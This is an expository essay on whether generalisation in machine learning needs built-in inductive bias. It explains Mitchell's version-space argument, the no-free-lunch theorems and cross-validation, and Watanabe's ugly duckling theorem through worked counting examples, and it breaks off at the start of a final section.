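# Whether generalisation needs a built-in similarity prior: the no-free-lunch and ugly duckling theorems and what they imply for trained networks

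## Why data alone do not settle the next case

Machine learning programs learn to make predictions from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A spam filter trained on last year's email, for instance, has to sort next year's. Applying what was learned from old cases to new ones is called generalisation, and philosophers have doubted since the eighteenth century that anyone can justify it. Two mathematical results sharpen this doubt for learning programs. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all learners do equally well on unseen cases if every possible rule counts equally. The ugly duckling theorem shows that any two distinct objects share the same number of properties if every property counts equally. People often take these theorems to show that a learner must favour some similarities over others from the outset. Whether it must depends a good deal on what "from the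 outset" means, and also on an older argument that uses only counting.

### The supervised learning setting

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the standard setting with an example about papayas. A visitor to a Pacific island wants to tell tasty papayas from bad ones before she buys them. She describes each fruit by its colour and softness, which together form the *input*. The *label* is 1 if the papaya is tasty and 0 if it is not. A true rule, the *target function*, gives every papaya its correct label, but the visitor does not know this rule. She has only a *training set*, a finite list of papayas she has tasted, each with its label. The *learner* (the visitor, or a program doing her job) uses this list to produce a *hypothesis*, a rule that gives a label to every possible papaya. This is called supervised learning because the examples come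 with labels. The hypothesis generalises well if it is rarely wrong about papayas that were not on the list.

Fitting the training set is easy and guarantees very little about new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of a hypothesis that repeats the recorded label for every papaya in the training set and labels all others not tasty. Its training error is zero, so nothing in the training data contradicts it. But if half of all papayas are tasty and no new papaya exactly matches one in the training set, it is wrong half the time on new fruit.

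### Hume's problem of induction

David Hume described the general difficulty in 1739, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf that looks the same to nourish them too. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, this expectation presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume asks what could support that principle. Pure reasoning cannot support it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes tomorrow. Experience cannot either, because any argument from past experience to future cases already relies on the principle. Hume did not think that people would or should stop making such inferences, which he attributed to custom, a habit of the mind that he counted among the natural instincts.

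Hume's formula concerns objects that are "in appearance, similar". But every new loaf of bread resembles the old ones in some respects and differs in others, and the formula doesn't specify which respects matter. Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue" illustrates this problem.

### Mitchell's unbiased learner

Tom Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that learning programs face the same difficulty. Suppose a program keeps every hypothesis consistent with its training set and has no other reason to prefer one to another. Mitchell called the remaining hypotheses the version space. As Waters and Honenberger (2025) retell his argument in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, consistency with the data can never select among these hypotheses, since they are all consistent, so something other than the data has to decide.

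Flatiron Health's *Using inductive bias as a guide for effective machine learning prototyping* (2019) gives a small example in which the training data fit either answer equally well. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, each labelled TRUE or FALSE. In the training set, 2, 4 and 6 are TRUE, and 1, 3 and 5 are FALSE. The task is to label 7.

The six examples leave 94 numbers unlabelled. Each could have either label, so 2^94 complete labellings (about 2 × 10^28) agree with the examples. Seven is not among the examples, so these labellings form pairs that differ only in the label they give seven. Half of them (2^93) therefore label seven TRUE and half label it FALSE, and a learner that weights them all equally can only guess seven's label.

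Most people would immediately answer FALSE, because they have noticed that the labels so far match whether each number is odd or even. That rule is in the version space, the set of rules that fit all six examples. The version space also contains the rule that agrees with it up to six and labels every later number TRUE, along with trillions upon trillions of rules that label the later numbers in no pattern.

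More examples rule out labellings but do not help the learner predict the next label. Learning that seven is FALSE eliminates half of the remaining labellings, and the other 2^93 split evenly on eight. After the label for ninety-nine is revealed, two labellings are left, one for each answer at a hundred, so a learner that has seen 99 per cent of the domain still has no basis for predicting the last label.

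Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m distinct inputs observed, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and exactly k^(n−m−1) of them assign a given label to a given unseen input. So each label gets 1/k of the fitting functions, whatever the data were. In their example, inputs and outputs are the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, that every number goes to itself, sends 0 to 0. The cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations, but it sends 0 to 9.

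A small family of hypotheses is less likely to fit a sample by luck, so a good fit from a family as large and flexible as the cubics is weaker evidence. But Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the straight lines in this example form a family of 361 functions, and that the cubics starting with x³ − 4x², which include the rival, also number 361. The second family looks contrived, but because it is the same size as the first, we need a reason other than size to rule it out.

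The argument applies only to a learner that treats all the surviving hypotheses alike. Anyone who thinks the odd-even rule is more likely than a scramble escapes it, but only by adding an assumption that the six examples do not contain. In lecture notes, Riddle (1999) draws the usual conclusion that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything it has not seen. Not every assumption helps, however. Waters and Honenberger observe that the version space always contains at least one hypothesis that is wrong about every new case. If the odd-even rule is true, one such hypothesis follows it up to six and reverses it afterwards. A learner biased towards that hypothesis would do worse than one that declined to answer.

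### Inductive bias, priors and similarity

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner choose one prediction over another when the data allow both. The term is neutral. Waters and Honenberger stress that the choice goes beyond the training data but may still rest on excellent knowledge of the subject. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to name another valid string. One learner might offer "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line, while another with a different bias might offer "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original.

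Some biases rule out some boundaries entirely. A linear classifier, as Flatiron Health notes, can learn only a straight boundary between two classes. Other biases, such as a penalty on large weights, make some boundaries take more data to learn without excluding them.

A *prior* is narrower. It is a weighting of possible functions or hypotheses, fixed before the data in question are seen. A Bayesian learner starts with these weights, discards the hypotheses that the data contradict, and predicts with the weight that remains. Suppose that in the 1-to-100 problem the odd-even rule starts with half of the weight, and all 2^100 labellings share the other half equally. The six examples leave the rule's half untouched and cut the other half by a factor of 64. The probability that seven is FALSE is then 129/130, or about 99 per cent. If the rule had started with a weight of one in a thousand, the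 same six examples would give only 53 per cent, but twenty examples of the same pattern would raise the probability for the next prediction above 99.9 per cent. A prior that gives a rule little weight can therefore still lead to confident predictions from that rule, provided there are enough data.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a Bayesian who begins with equal weight on every function still gives each of the k labels probability 1/k at every unseen input, however large the training set. The essay *Inductive Bias* compares this to an urn filled with balls chosen independently, each with a known one-in-four chance of being red. However many red balls are drawn, the chance that the next is red stays at one in four. An observer with such a prior learns nothing false from the data, but he also learns nothing about cases he has not seen.

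A *similarity prior* is an inductive bias that specifies how far a label seen at one input should carry over to another. Hume's principle of resemblance is a vague example, which the nearest-neighbour classifier makes precise. The classifier stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the stored input at the smallest distance. Someone has to choose how to measure that distance, so the method relies on an assumption even though it has no formula to fit.

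In the six-number example, with the ordinary distance between numbers, the nearest stored neighbour of every number from seven to a hundred is six, so the program labels all ninety-four of them TRUE. If the distance instead adds 100 whenever one number is odd and the other even, the nearest neighbour of seven is five, so the program labels seven FALSE, and it follows the odd-even rule up to a hundred. Both versions label the six training examples perfectly. If the odd-even rule is the target function, the second distance gets all ninety-four new cases right and the first gets forty-seven. If instead every number above six is TRUE, the scores are reversed.

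Testing the two distances on the six known numbers favours the second, but it does not break Mitchell's tie. If we hide each number in turn and predict its label from the other five, the second distance is right all six times and the first is wrong every time. The 2^94 labellings still split evenly at seven. The test is sensible, and people often rely on tests like it, but trusting it means assuming that a distance that worked among the first six numbers will also work among the rest. That assumption is reasonable, but it is another inductive bias.

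According to Flatiron Health, nearly all learning algorithms tend to give the same class to items that lie close together in some feature space. Nearest-neighbour programs are unusual only in making their distance measure explicit.

### Four senses of "built in"

If some preference has to be in place before the data arrive, the next question is where it comes from. "Built in" can mean at least four things, and people arguing about built-in bias often switch between these meanings without noticing.

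"Built-in" can mean innate. In a neural network, the architecture (the pattern of connections) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the connection strengths during training) are innate. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about one corner carries over to the others. *Physics-Informed Inductive Biases for Voltage Prediction in Distribution Grids* (2025) counts such layers as structural priors. Animals have innate biases too. Rats learn to avoid a food that was followed by nausea, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report experiments in which rats did not learn to associate food with an electric shock, even after repeated trials.

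*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate over language models and linguistics, likens the innate biases of large networks to a collection of soft constraints from many sources, in contrast to a grammar in which the learner chooses between a few fixed options. Two critics, Rawski and Heinz, reply that every learner is under a hard constraint, since the set of hypotheses it can compute is fixed. Both points seem right, because a network can be limited to a fixed but very wide set of hypotheses and still have only soft preferences among them.

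"Built in" can also refer to features that a designer chose. The papaya buyer picked colour and softness because of her experience with other fruit. Flatiron Health's engineers, working with scanned genetic test reports, replaced every percentage from 1 to 50 with one token and every higher percentage with another. The change added no information, but it improved their linear model considerably, because 3 per cent and 48 per cent now counted as the same feature.

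A textbook section called *Limitations* gives a purer example. It describes eight objects by three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, and then again by a, b and c. Feature a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b when exactly one of x and y is, and c when exactly one of y and z is. Each description can be recovered from the other. Yet the object with x, y and z all false and the object with all three true differ in every feature of the first description and only in a in the second. A nearest-neighbour program that counts differing features would therefore place them as far apart as possible under the first description and next to each other under the second.

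The phrase can also mean a model class that someone chose for one task. For the papayas, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest allowing only hypotheses in which the tasty fruit are those inside a rectangle in the plane of colour and softness. Someone has to choose this class before tasting any papayas, so the choice should draw on what they already know about fruit. Riddle's notes make a similar point about Candidate-Elimination, a classic version-space algorithm, which could generalise beyond its examples only because it assumed that the target was a conjunction of attribute values, such as "red and soft".

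Finally, a preference can be built in for one task because the system learned it in earlier training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* points out that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. These biases are in place before the new task's data arrive, even if no engineer specified them.

Whether generalisation needs a built-in similarity prior depends on which of these meanings is intended. If the question is whether a designer must supply the features or a model class for the task, the record in image recognition suggests not. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that networks with little more than convolution and a few invariances far outperformed systems that used hand-designed image features, and they add that methods with even weaker built-in structure have since largely displaced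 convolutional networks. If the question is whether something must favour some predictions before the data in question arrive, Mitchell's argument implies that it must, and earlier training can provide that preference.

But earlier training is also learning from data, so the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as an input and its complete solution as the label. After any number of solved problems, the sequences that fit the record are still split evenly among all possible solutions to the next one. They apply the same argument to evolution. In their example, each creature in a vast population is born with a fixed function from situations to responses, and only those that respond correctly on each of three days survive. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. A series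 of acquired preferences must therefore start from at least one that was not learned from data. The count does not determine how strong or specific that starting preference must be, and a slight preference for some functions is a much weaker requirement than a ready-made measure of similarity.

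## The no-free-lunch theorems for learning

Mitchell's unbiased learner gives equal weight to every hypothesis that fits the training data, so it cannot choose between them. The no-free-lunch theorem instead gives equal weight to every possible target function, so it applies even to learners that strongly prefer some hypotheses. Averaged over these targets, any prediction method, careful or perverse, gets half of the unseen cases wrong.

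### Statement and proof

Let X be a finite set of n inputs, and let the target function f label each of them 0 or 1. The learner receives the correct labels of m distinct inputs, where m is smaller than n, and may use any procedure to produce a hypothesis h that labels all n. The *off-training-set error* of h is the fraction of the n − m unseen inputs that h labels wrongly. According to the theorem, for every learner and every choice of the m training inputs, the off-training-set error averaged over all 2^n target functions is exactly 1/2.

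The proof uses the fact that averaging over all 2^n functions with equal weight is the same as labelling each input by a separate fair coin toss. The tosses for the m training inputs determine the training set, and therefore h. The tosses for the other inputs are independent of h, so whichever label h gives an unseen input, that label is wrong with probability 1/2. The expected error averaged over the unseen inputs is therefore 1/2. A learner that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic learners, so its expected error is also 1/2.

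The unseen inputs don't have to count equally. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, weights the error at each unseen input by how often that input comes up, and the proof still works because the expected error is 1/2 at every one of them. But the proof requires that nobody choose the training inputs by looking at the other labels. For example, if a cook always serves every tasty dish before any bad one, a diner who gets a bad dish can predict the rest perfectly, because they are all bad.

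### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell. Each feature has two values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. We can write each kind as three bits, where the first is 1 if the bowl is hot, the second is 1 if it is bright, and the third is 1 if it does not smell. In the paper, the learner has tasted six kinds. Suppose instead that it has tasted five, of which 011 was tasty and 000, 001, 010 and 100 were not. It has yet to taste 101, 110 and 111.

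One learner looks for a rule that fits the data and chooses "tasty if at least two bits are 1". This rule is right about all five tasted bowls and predicts that the other three are tasty. A second learner looks for the worst fit it can find and chooses the opposite rule, which is wrong about all five and predicts that the other three are not tasty. Eight target functions agree with the five tasted bowls, one for each way of labelling the other three.

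| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Errors of the best-fit learner | Errors of the worst-fit learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of three predictions gives the same totals. One completion agrees with it everywhere, three differ from it in one place, three in two, and one in all three. That makes 12 errors over eight completions, an average of 1.5 out of 3, or one half. The same holds for each of the 32 ways of labelling the five tasted bowls, so the average error rate over all 256 target functions is also one half.

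The tie depends on leaving the tasted bowls out of the score. If the next bowl is equally likely to be any of the eight kinds, the best-fit learner is wrong 3/16 of the time on average and the worst-fit learner 13/16 of the time, only because the best-fit learner remembers what it has tasted. Off-training-set error removes this advantage. Wolpert introduced the measure in the 1990s and argued that it was the more natural one. By 2021 he called it a tool for separating the ability to recall old cases from the ability to predict new ones, and neither right nor wrong in itself.

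Learning the outcome after each prediction doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also consider someone who guesses on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, and finds out each day before guessing again. There are eight possible three-day histories and 128 methods of guessing from past days. Each method makes no errors in one of the histories, one error in three of them, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

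### What Schaffer and Wolpert proved

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with an equal degree of bad performance in others. Here good and bad mean better and worse than guessing. If we score each learner by its accuracy on unseen inputs minus one half, the scores add up to zero over all targets. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply from 1995, accepts the law as true but objects that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe, which is a question about whether the equal weights are warranted and not about the proof. (A similar zero-sum law holds for kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity scores between inputs. AIhub describes it as a fixed budget of learnability, equal to the size of the training set.)

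Wolpert (1996) proved a more general family of results in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. He had begun publishing these results in 1992, and he credited the computer scientist David Haussler with the name "no free lunch". His framework allows random learners and noisy targets, where the same kind of oatmeal is tasty on some days and not on others. With a noisy target, each input has its own probability of the label 1, and Wolpert averages uniformly over all values of that probability from 0 to 1. The mean probability is one half, so the result is the same as with coins.

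Wolpert took several different averages. Write C for the off-training-set error, d for the training set and m for its size. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists four expected errors for which he showed that all learners are equal on average:

- E(C | f, d) fixes both the target and the training set.
- E(C | f, m) fixes the target and averages over training sets of a given size, as most of learning theory does.
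- E(C | d) fixes the training set and averages over targets, as a Bayesian does.
- E(C | m) fixes only the size and averages over both.

For the first two, averaging uniformly over targets gives every learner the same value. The last two already contain a prior over targets, and if that prior is uniform, every learner gets the same value.

He also averaged over the priors themselves. If we weight all possible priors equally, then by symmetry each target receives the same total weight, and the learners tie again. For any prior that suits one learner better than another, there are others that reverse the advantage. One could object to a uniform prior on the grounds that the real world favours some targets, but choosing a learner on that basis would require knowing which ones. The mathematics does not settle whether anyone should average over targets or priors in this way.

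People often summarise the no-free-lunch theorems by saying that learner A beats learner B on as many targets as B beats A. This is true for a single training set, because if A wins on a target, flipping the target's labels at the unseen inputs where A and B disagree makes B win by the same margin. When we average each learner's error over training sets, the total margins of A's wins and B's wins must still match, but the number of wins need not. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that A may beat B by some margin on certain targets while B never beats A by as much on any target. B then has to make up the difference with smaller wins on more targets. He speculates that such head-to-head differences might one day help to justify some common methods.

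Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a separate theorem about search, in which an algorithm looks for a high or low value of an unknown function by choosing new points to evaluate one at a time. All such algorithms perform equally when averaged over all functions on a finite space. The theorem does not cover predicting labels from a fixed training set.

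### Why squared error is different

The coin argument assumes that every wrong label incurs the same loss. Wolpert's general condition is that the loss must be *homogeneous*, meaning that its sum over all possible true labels is the same for every prediction. Counting mistakes satisfies this condition because, with three possible labels for example, every prediction is wrong for two of them.

The no-free-lunch result requires every guess to have the same average penalty across the possible labels, and squared error does not meet this condition. Suppose people rate their oatmeal 0, 1 or 2, and the penalty is the square of the distance between the guess and the true rating. A guess of 1 has a penalty of 1, 0 or 1, which averages 2/3. A guess of 0 has a penalty of 0, 1 or 4, which averages 5/3. So a learner that always answers 1 beats a learner that always answers 0, even when all targets count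 equally. Guesses can also differ in average penalty with only two labels, 0 and 1, if the learner may answer with a number between them. The penalty for answering 1/2 is always 1/4, while the penalty for answering 0 or 1 averages 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that if the penalty is the plain distance instead, answering between the two labels gains nothing, and every learner averages 1/2.

Wolpert's companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), is about differences between learners that remain under the uniform average. The advantage in the ratings example is real, but it does not come from learning. The middle answer is the safest one at every unseen input before the learner has seen any data, and under the uniform average it remains the safest whatever data the learner sees.

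### The worst-case version

Textbooks often give a different theorem under the same name. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, for any learner for two labels and any training set size m smaller than half the number of inputs, there is a distribution over the inputs and a target function on which the learner does badly. With probability at least 1/7 over the random draw of the training set, its hypothesis has an error of at least 1/8. This error covers all inputs, seen and unseen, each weighted by its probability. The target is learnable, since a learner that always outputs that function has no error.

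The proof takes any 2m equally likely inputs and labels each by a fair coin flip. A training set of m draws shows the learner at most m of them, so at least half remain unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average cannot exceed every value in it, so at least one labelling gives this learner an expected error of 1/4 or more.

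The last step turns this expectation into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error on that labelling is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) generalises the theorem to larger sets of labels, with a tighter bound when there are three or more, and uses it to prove limits on language models. The theorem also depends on the uniform distribution over inputs. If nine bowls in ten are of one kind, a learner that has tasted that kind once and remembers it has an error of at most 10 per cent. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes this point using Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. If we know that the entropy is small, the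 original theorem no longer applies.

This theorem differs from the averaged one in the order of its quantifiers. We fix a learner first, then construct a target on which it fails. A different learner may need a different target. The theorem doesn't establish how common such targets are, and it doesn't require weighting all targets equally. It also allows some learners to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, in which every computable method has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in some other cases too. There is therefore always a better computable method and never a best one, whereas in the averaged theorem all learners perform equally well.

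The sample size is also fixed before the target is chosen. *No free lunch theorems*, a reference page separate from the similarly titled website above, notes that the result holds even for consistent learners, whose predictions approach the best possible as the data grow. For any fixed amount of data, there is some distribution on which such a learner still does poorly.

### Why learning bounds survive

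Many guarantees in learning theory hold whatever the target is, which at first sight contradicts the no-free-lunch theorems. The standard example is *empirical risk minimisation*, in which someone supplies a class F of hypotheses and the learner picks the one with the fewest errors on the training set. If the n training examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the learner's expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n), where |F| is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, that is less than two percentage points.

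The guarantee compares the learner with the best hypothesis in F, which may itself be useless. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no features, which gives about a trillion possible inputs, and each input's label is set by a coin flip. A rule fixed in advance will be right about nearly half the inputs, and even the best of 1,000 such rules will typically beat one half by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The learner does come close to the best rule in the class, but that rule is hardly better than guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that a learner that picks the hypothesis with the most training errors similarly ends up close to the *worst* rule in F. Under the uniform average, the best and worst rules are both about as good as guessing, so the two learners can tie without violating either guarantee.

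The worst-case theorem is consistent with this too. It applies to a learner together with its class, and the learner fails on a target that no hypothesis in the class matches well. If we try to prevent this by putting every possible function into F, ln|F| grows to 0.69 times the number of inputs. When there are fewer than half as many examples as inputs, the bound then allows an error more than 83 percentage points above the best, which is too weak to be a useful guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the general problem as a choice between overfitting, where a hypothesis does much better on the training set than on new cases, and underfitting, where no available hypothesis fits well. A small class can provably prevent overfitting, and a class that contains every function prevents underfitting, but we cannot prove that both are avoided without assuming something about the target.

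In his 1996 paper, Wolpert argued that the guarantees do not justify inferring that off-training-set error is probably low when the training error is low, the class is small and the training set is large. Suppose coin flips decide the labels. A rule fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels in a training set, but if it does match them, its chance of being right about the next new input is still one half. The guarantees limit how likely such a fluke is before anyone sees the data, but not how likely it is that a good fit we have already seen is a fluke, because that depends on how likely good rules were in the first place.

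Wolpert also attributed some of the apparent conflict to the choice of error measure, since most guarantees include inputs already in the training set. This seems to matter less than he suggested. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for 40 yes-or-no features with all inputs equally likely. With fewer than a million examples, leaving out the training inputs changes the expected error by less than about one part in a million, so this difference cannot explain how ties and guarantees coexist.

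### Cross-validation

In practice, people choose between learning methods by testing them. In *cross-validation*, they hide part of the training set, train each method on the rest, check its predictions on the hidden part, and repeat this with other parts hidden. They then choose the method with the fewest errors. This seems to avoid the theorem's limits, because the data appear to show which bias suits the problem.

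Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite learning algorithms. Scientist A runs cross-validation and uses the algorithm with the lowest error, while scientist B uses the one with the highest error, a procedure known as anti-cross-validation. Each scientist's list and selection rule together form a fixed procedure that takes a training set and returns a hypothesis. Any such procedure is a learner in the theorem's sense, so both have the same average error under the theorem's assumptions.

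The odd-even problem from the previous section illustrates the tie. The test on the six known numbers favoured the odd-even distance, so Scientist A labels the odd numbers from 7 to 99 FALSE. Scientist B uses the ordinary distance and labels them TRUE. They agree on all the even numbers, so only the 47 odd ones affect who wins. Flipping the target's labels on those 47 numbers turns any target on which A wins into one on which B wins, and since 47 is odd there are no draws. Each scientist therefore wins on exactly 2^93 of the 2^94 remaining targets.

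Holding out a fresh test set doesn't change this. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws random hypotheses that fit the training data until one also passes a test on held-out inputs. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, a random hypothesis gets five held-out numbers right about once in 2.5 million tries. The one that finally passes still has only a 1 in 19 chance of being right about any further number, just as it would if the five had been extra training examples.

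Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is misleading to conclude that cross-validation has no more justification than its opposite, anti-cross-validation. They analyse a simple version in which a list of k algorithms train on the first half of n examples and are compared on the second half. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error of the chosen algorithm is at most √(ln k / n) above that of the best algorithm on the list. For ten algorithms and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.5 percentage points. Under the same conditions, anti-cross-validation approaches the worst algorithm on the list. So a reason to think that some algorithm on the list suits the problem is also a reason to use cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cannot imagine a condition that would support a similar guarantee for anti-cross-validation.

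This seems right, and it is compatible with the tie. The guarantee is relative to the methods on the list, and none of them is any good on a typical target from the uniform average. Anyone who trusts cross-validation to find a method that works is assuming that real targets are not like this. Wolpert infers that this assumption must correspond to some prior over targets. Scientists argue constantly about other priors, such as a preference for smooth functions, but he observes that nobody disputes this one, even though nobody has managed to write it down.

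## The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe showed in the 1960s that every pair of distinct objects shares the same number of properties if all properties count equally. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's story of a cygnet that hatches among ducklings, because by this count an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. The result limits one way of avoiding the no-free-lunch theorem, which gives every target function the same weight. A learner could instead favour functions that give similar objects similar labels, but if it measures similarity by counting shared properties, it has to weight some properties more than others.

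### Statement and proof

Suppose there are n kinds of object, described by a finite list of yes-or-no features, and any two kinds differ in at least one feature. A *predicate* is a condition that each kind meets or fails, such as "is white" or "is white or has webbed feet". The theorem covers every predicate we can build from the features with "and", "or" and "not". Any two kinds both meet exactly 2^(n−2) of these predicates.

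The count is *extensional*, meaning that two predicates count as one if exactly the same kinds satisfy them. "White" and "not unwhite" therefore count once. Blumson defends a similar rule in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* with the example of triangles. "Triangular" and "trilateral" differ in meaning, but any shape that satisfies one must satisfy the other, so counting both would count a single similarity twice.

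Counted this way, a predicate is the set of kinds that satisfy it, and every set of kinds has a predicate. To pick out one kind, we say which features it has and which it lacks, as in "white, not large and not web-footed". No other kind fits that description. To pick out several kinds, we join their descriptions with "or", and for the empty set we use a contradiction such as "white and not white". The n kinds therefore give 2^n predicates.

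If x and y are two different kinds, a predicate that both satisfy is a set that contains both. Each of the other n − 2 kinds may be in the set or out of it, so there are 2^(n−2) such predicates whatever x and y are like, which proves the theorem. By the same reasoning, 2^(n−2) predicates apply to x but not y, as many apply to y but not x, and as many apply to neither.

Blumson applies the count to a die. It can land in six ways, so there are 64 predicates about how it lands, and any two results share 16 of them. By this count, a three has as much in common with a four as with a five, even though three and five are both odd and both prime.

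Any measure of similarity that depends only on these numbers must give every pair the same score. In Blumson's illustration, the score is the number of properties two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them has. This is always 1/3, so by this measure a raven is as similar to a writing desk as it is to a magpie.

### Four birds and sixteen predicates

Suppose we describe each kind of bird with only two bits, the first for whether it is large and the second for whether it is white. A swan is then 11 and a blackbird is 00. On these two features, 00 differs from 01 in one bit and from 11 in two, so it is nearer to 01. But large and white are only two of the sixteen possible predicates on the four kinds of bird, and the table shows which kinds satisfy each one.

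| Predicate | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large and not large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither large nor white | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| white but not large | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| large but not white | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| large and white | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not large | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not white | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both or neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| exactly one of the two | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| white | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
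| large | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| not both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| white or not large | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| large or not white | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| large or white | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| large or not large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The kinds 00 and 01 share four predicates, which are "not large", "not both", "white or not large" and "large or not large". The kinds 00 and 11 also share four, namely "both or neither", "white or not large", "large or not white" and "large or not large". For every pair of kinds, four predicates are true of both, four are true of neither, and eight are true of only one.

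All pairs of birds remain equally similar if we remove the two trivial predicates, one that applies to every bird and one that applies to none. In each pair, three of the remaining predicates apply to both birds, three apply to neither, and eight apply to only one.

The tie appears with only three of the sixteen predicates. If we start with "large" and "white" and add "exactly one of the two", each pair of kinds agrees on exactly one of the three. For example, 00 agrees with 01 about "large", with 10 about "white", and with 11 about "exactly one of the two", which is false of both.

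Fewer predicates remain distinct if some combination never occurs. If there are no large dark birds, for example, "large" and "large and white" apply to the same birds and so count as one predicate. The sixteen rows reduce to eight, and every pair of the remaining three kinds shares two predicates.

### Goodman's version and the infinite case

Nelson Goodman's 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" gives a quicker version that counts classes of things directly. In a universe of only three things, any two share exactly two classes, the pair itself and the class of all three. With n things, any two share 2^(n−2) classes out of 2^n − 1. The total is one lower than Watanabe's because Goodman leaves out the empty class.

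Goodman's version is short because it treats every class of things as a property. Anyone who thinks a property is more than a class of things can reject it at the start. Blumson instead counts predicates, and states as a separate premise that each predicate corresponds to a property. A critic who denies that "white or not large" is a real property can then accept the arithmetic and reject only that premise.

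Philosophers often state the argument more loosely, in terms of infinity. David Lewis wrote in 1983 that any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or completely unlike. Put this way, the problem can look like a confusion about infinity that more careful counting would remove.

The proof needs two further assumptions if there are infinitely many predicates. One is that we can join even infinitely many predicates with "and" or "or". This is controversial, because it is unclear whether an infinitely long phrase could be a predicate of any natural language. Blumson replies that a short predicate can be equivalent to an infinitely long one. For example, "has an odd age in years" applies to exactly the same people as an endless phrase that lists the ages 1, 3, 5 and so on, joined by "or". English has too few finite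 phrases to name every set of whole numbers, but Blumson needs only possible predicates, and he sees no reason why any given set could not have a short name in some possible language.

The other assumption is that "and" distributes over an infinite "or". For example, "square and red" must be equivalent to "square and scarlet, or square and crimson", and so on through every shade of red. Blumson considers this relatively uncontroversial. Given both assumptions, the predicates again match the sets of kinds one to one.

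However, Blumson argues that rejecting either assumption would not solve the problem, because the finite proof uses neither and already produces the tie with four birds. If anything, infinity makes the result less definite, since the score of 1/3 becomes one infinite number divided by another, which is undefined. We can get a definite answer again by tossing a fair coin for each kind to decide whether a predicate applies to it. The predicate then applies to both or neither of any two kinds with probability one half, however many kinds there are.

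### From equal similarity to no free lunch

A predicate divides the inputs into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A target function with labels 1 and 0 does the same, so Watanabe's 2^n predicates and the 2^n target functions of the no-free-lunch theorem are the same objects. Accounts of the ugly duckling theorem credit Woodward's *Computable and incomputable functions and search algorithms* (2009) with relating it to Schaffer's conservation law, which Woodward extends to countably infinite domains. The following derivation is not Woodward's and uses only the counts above.

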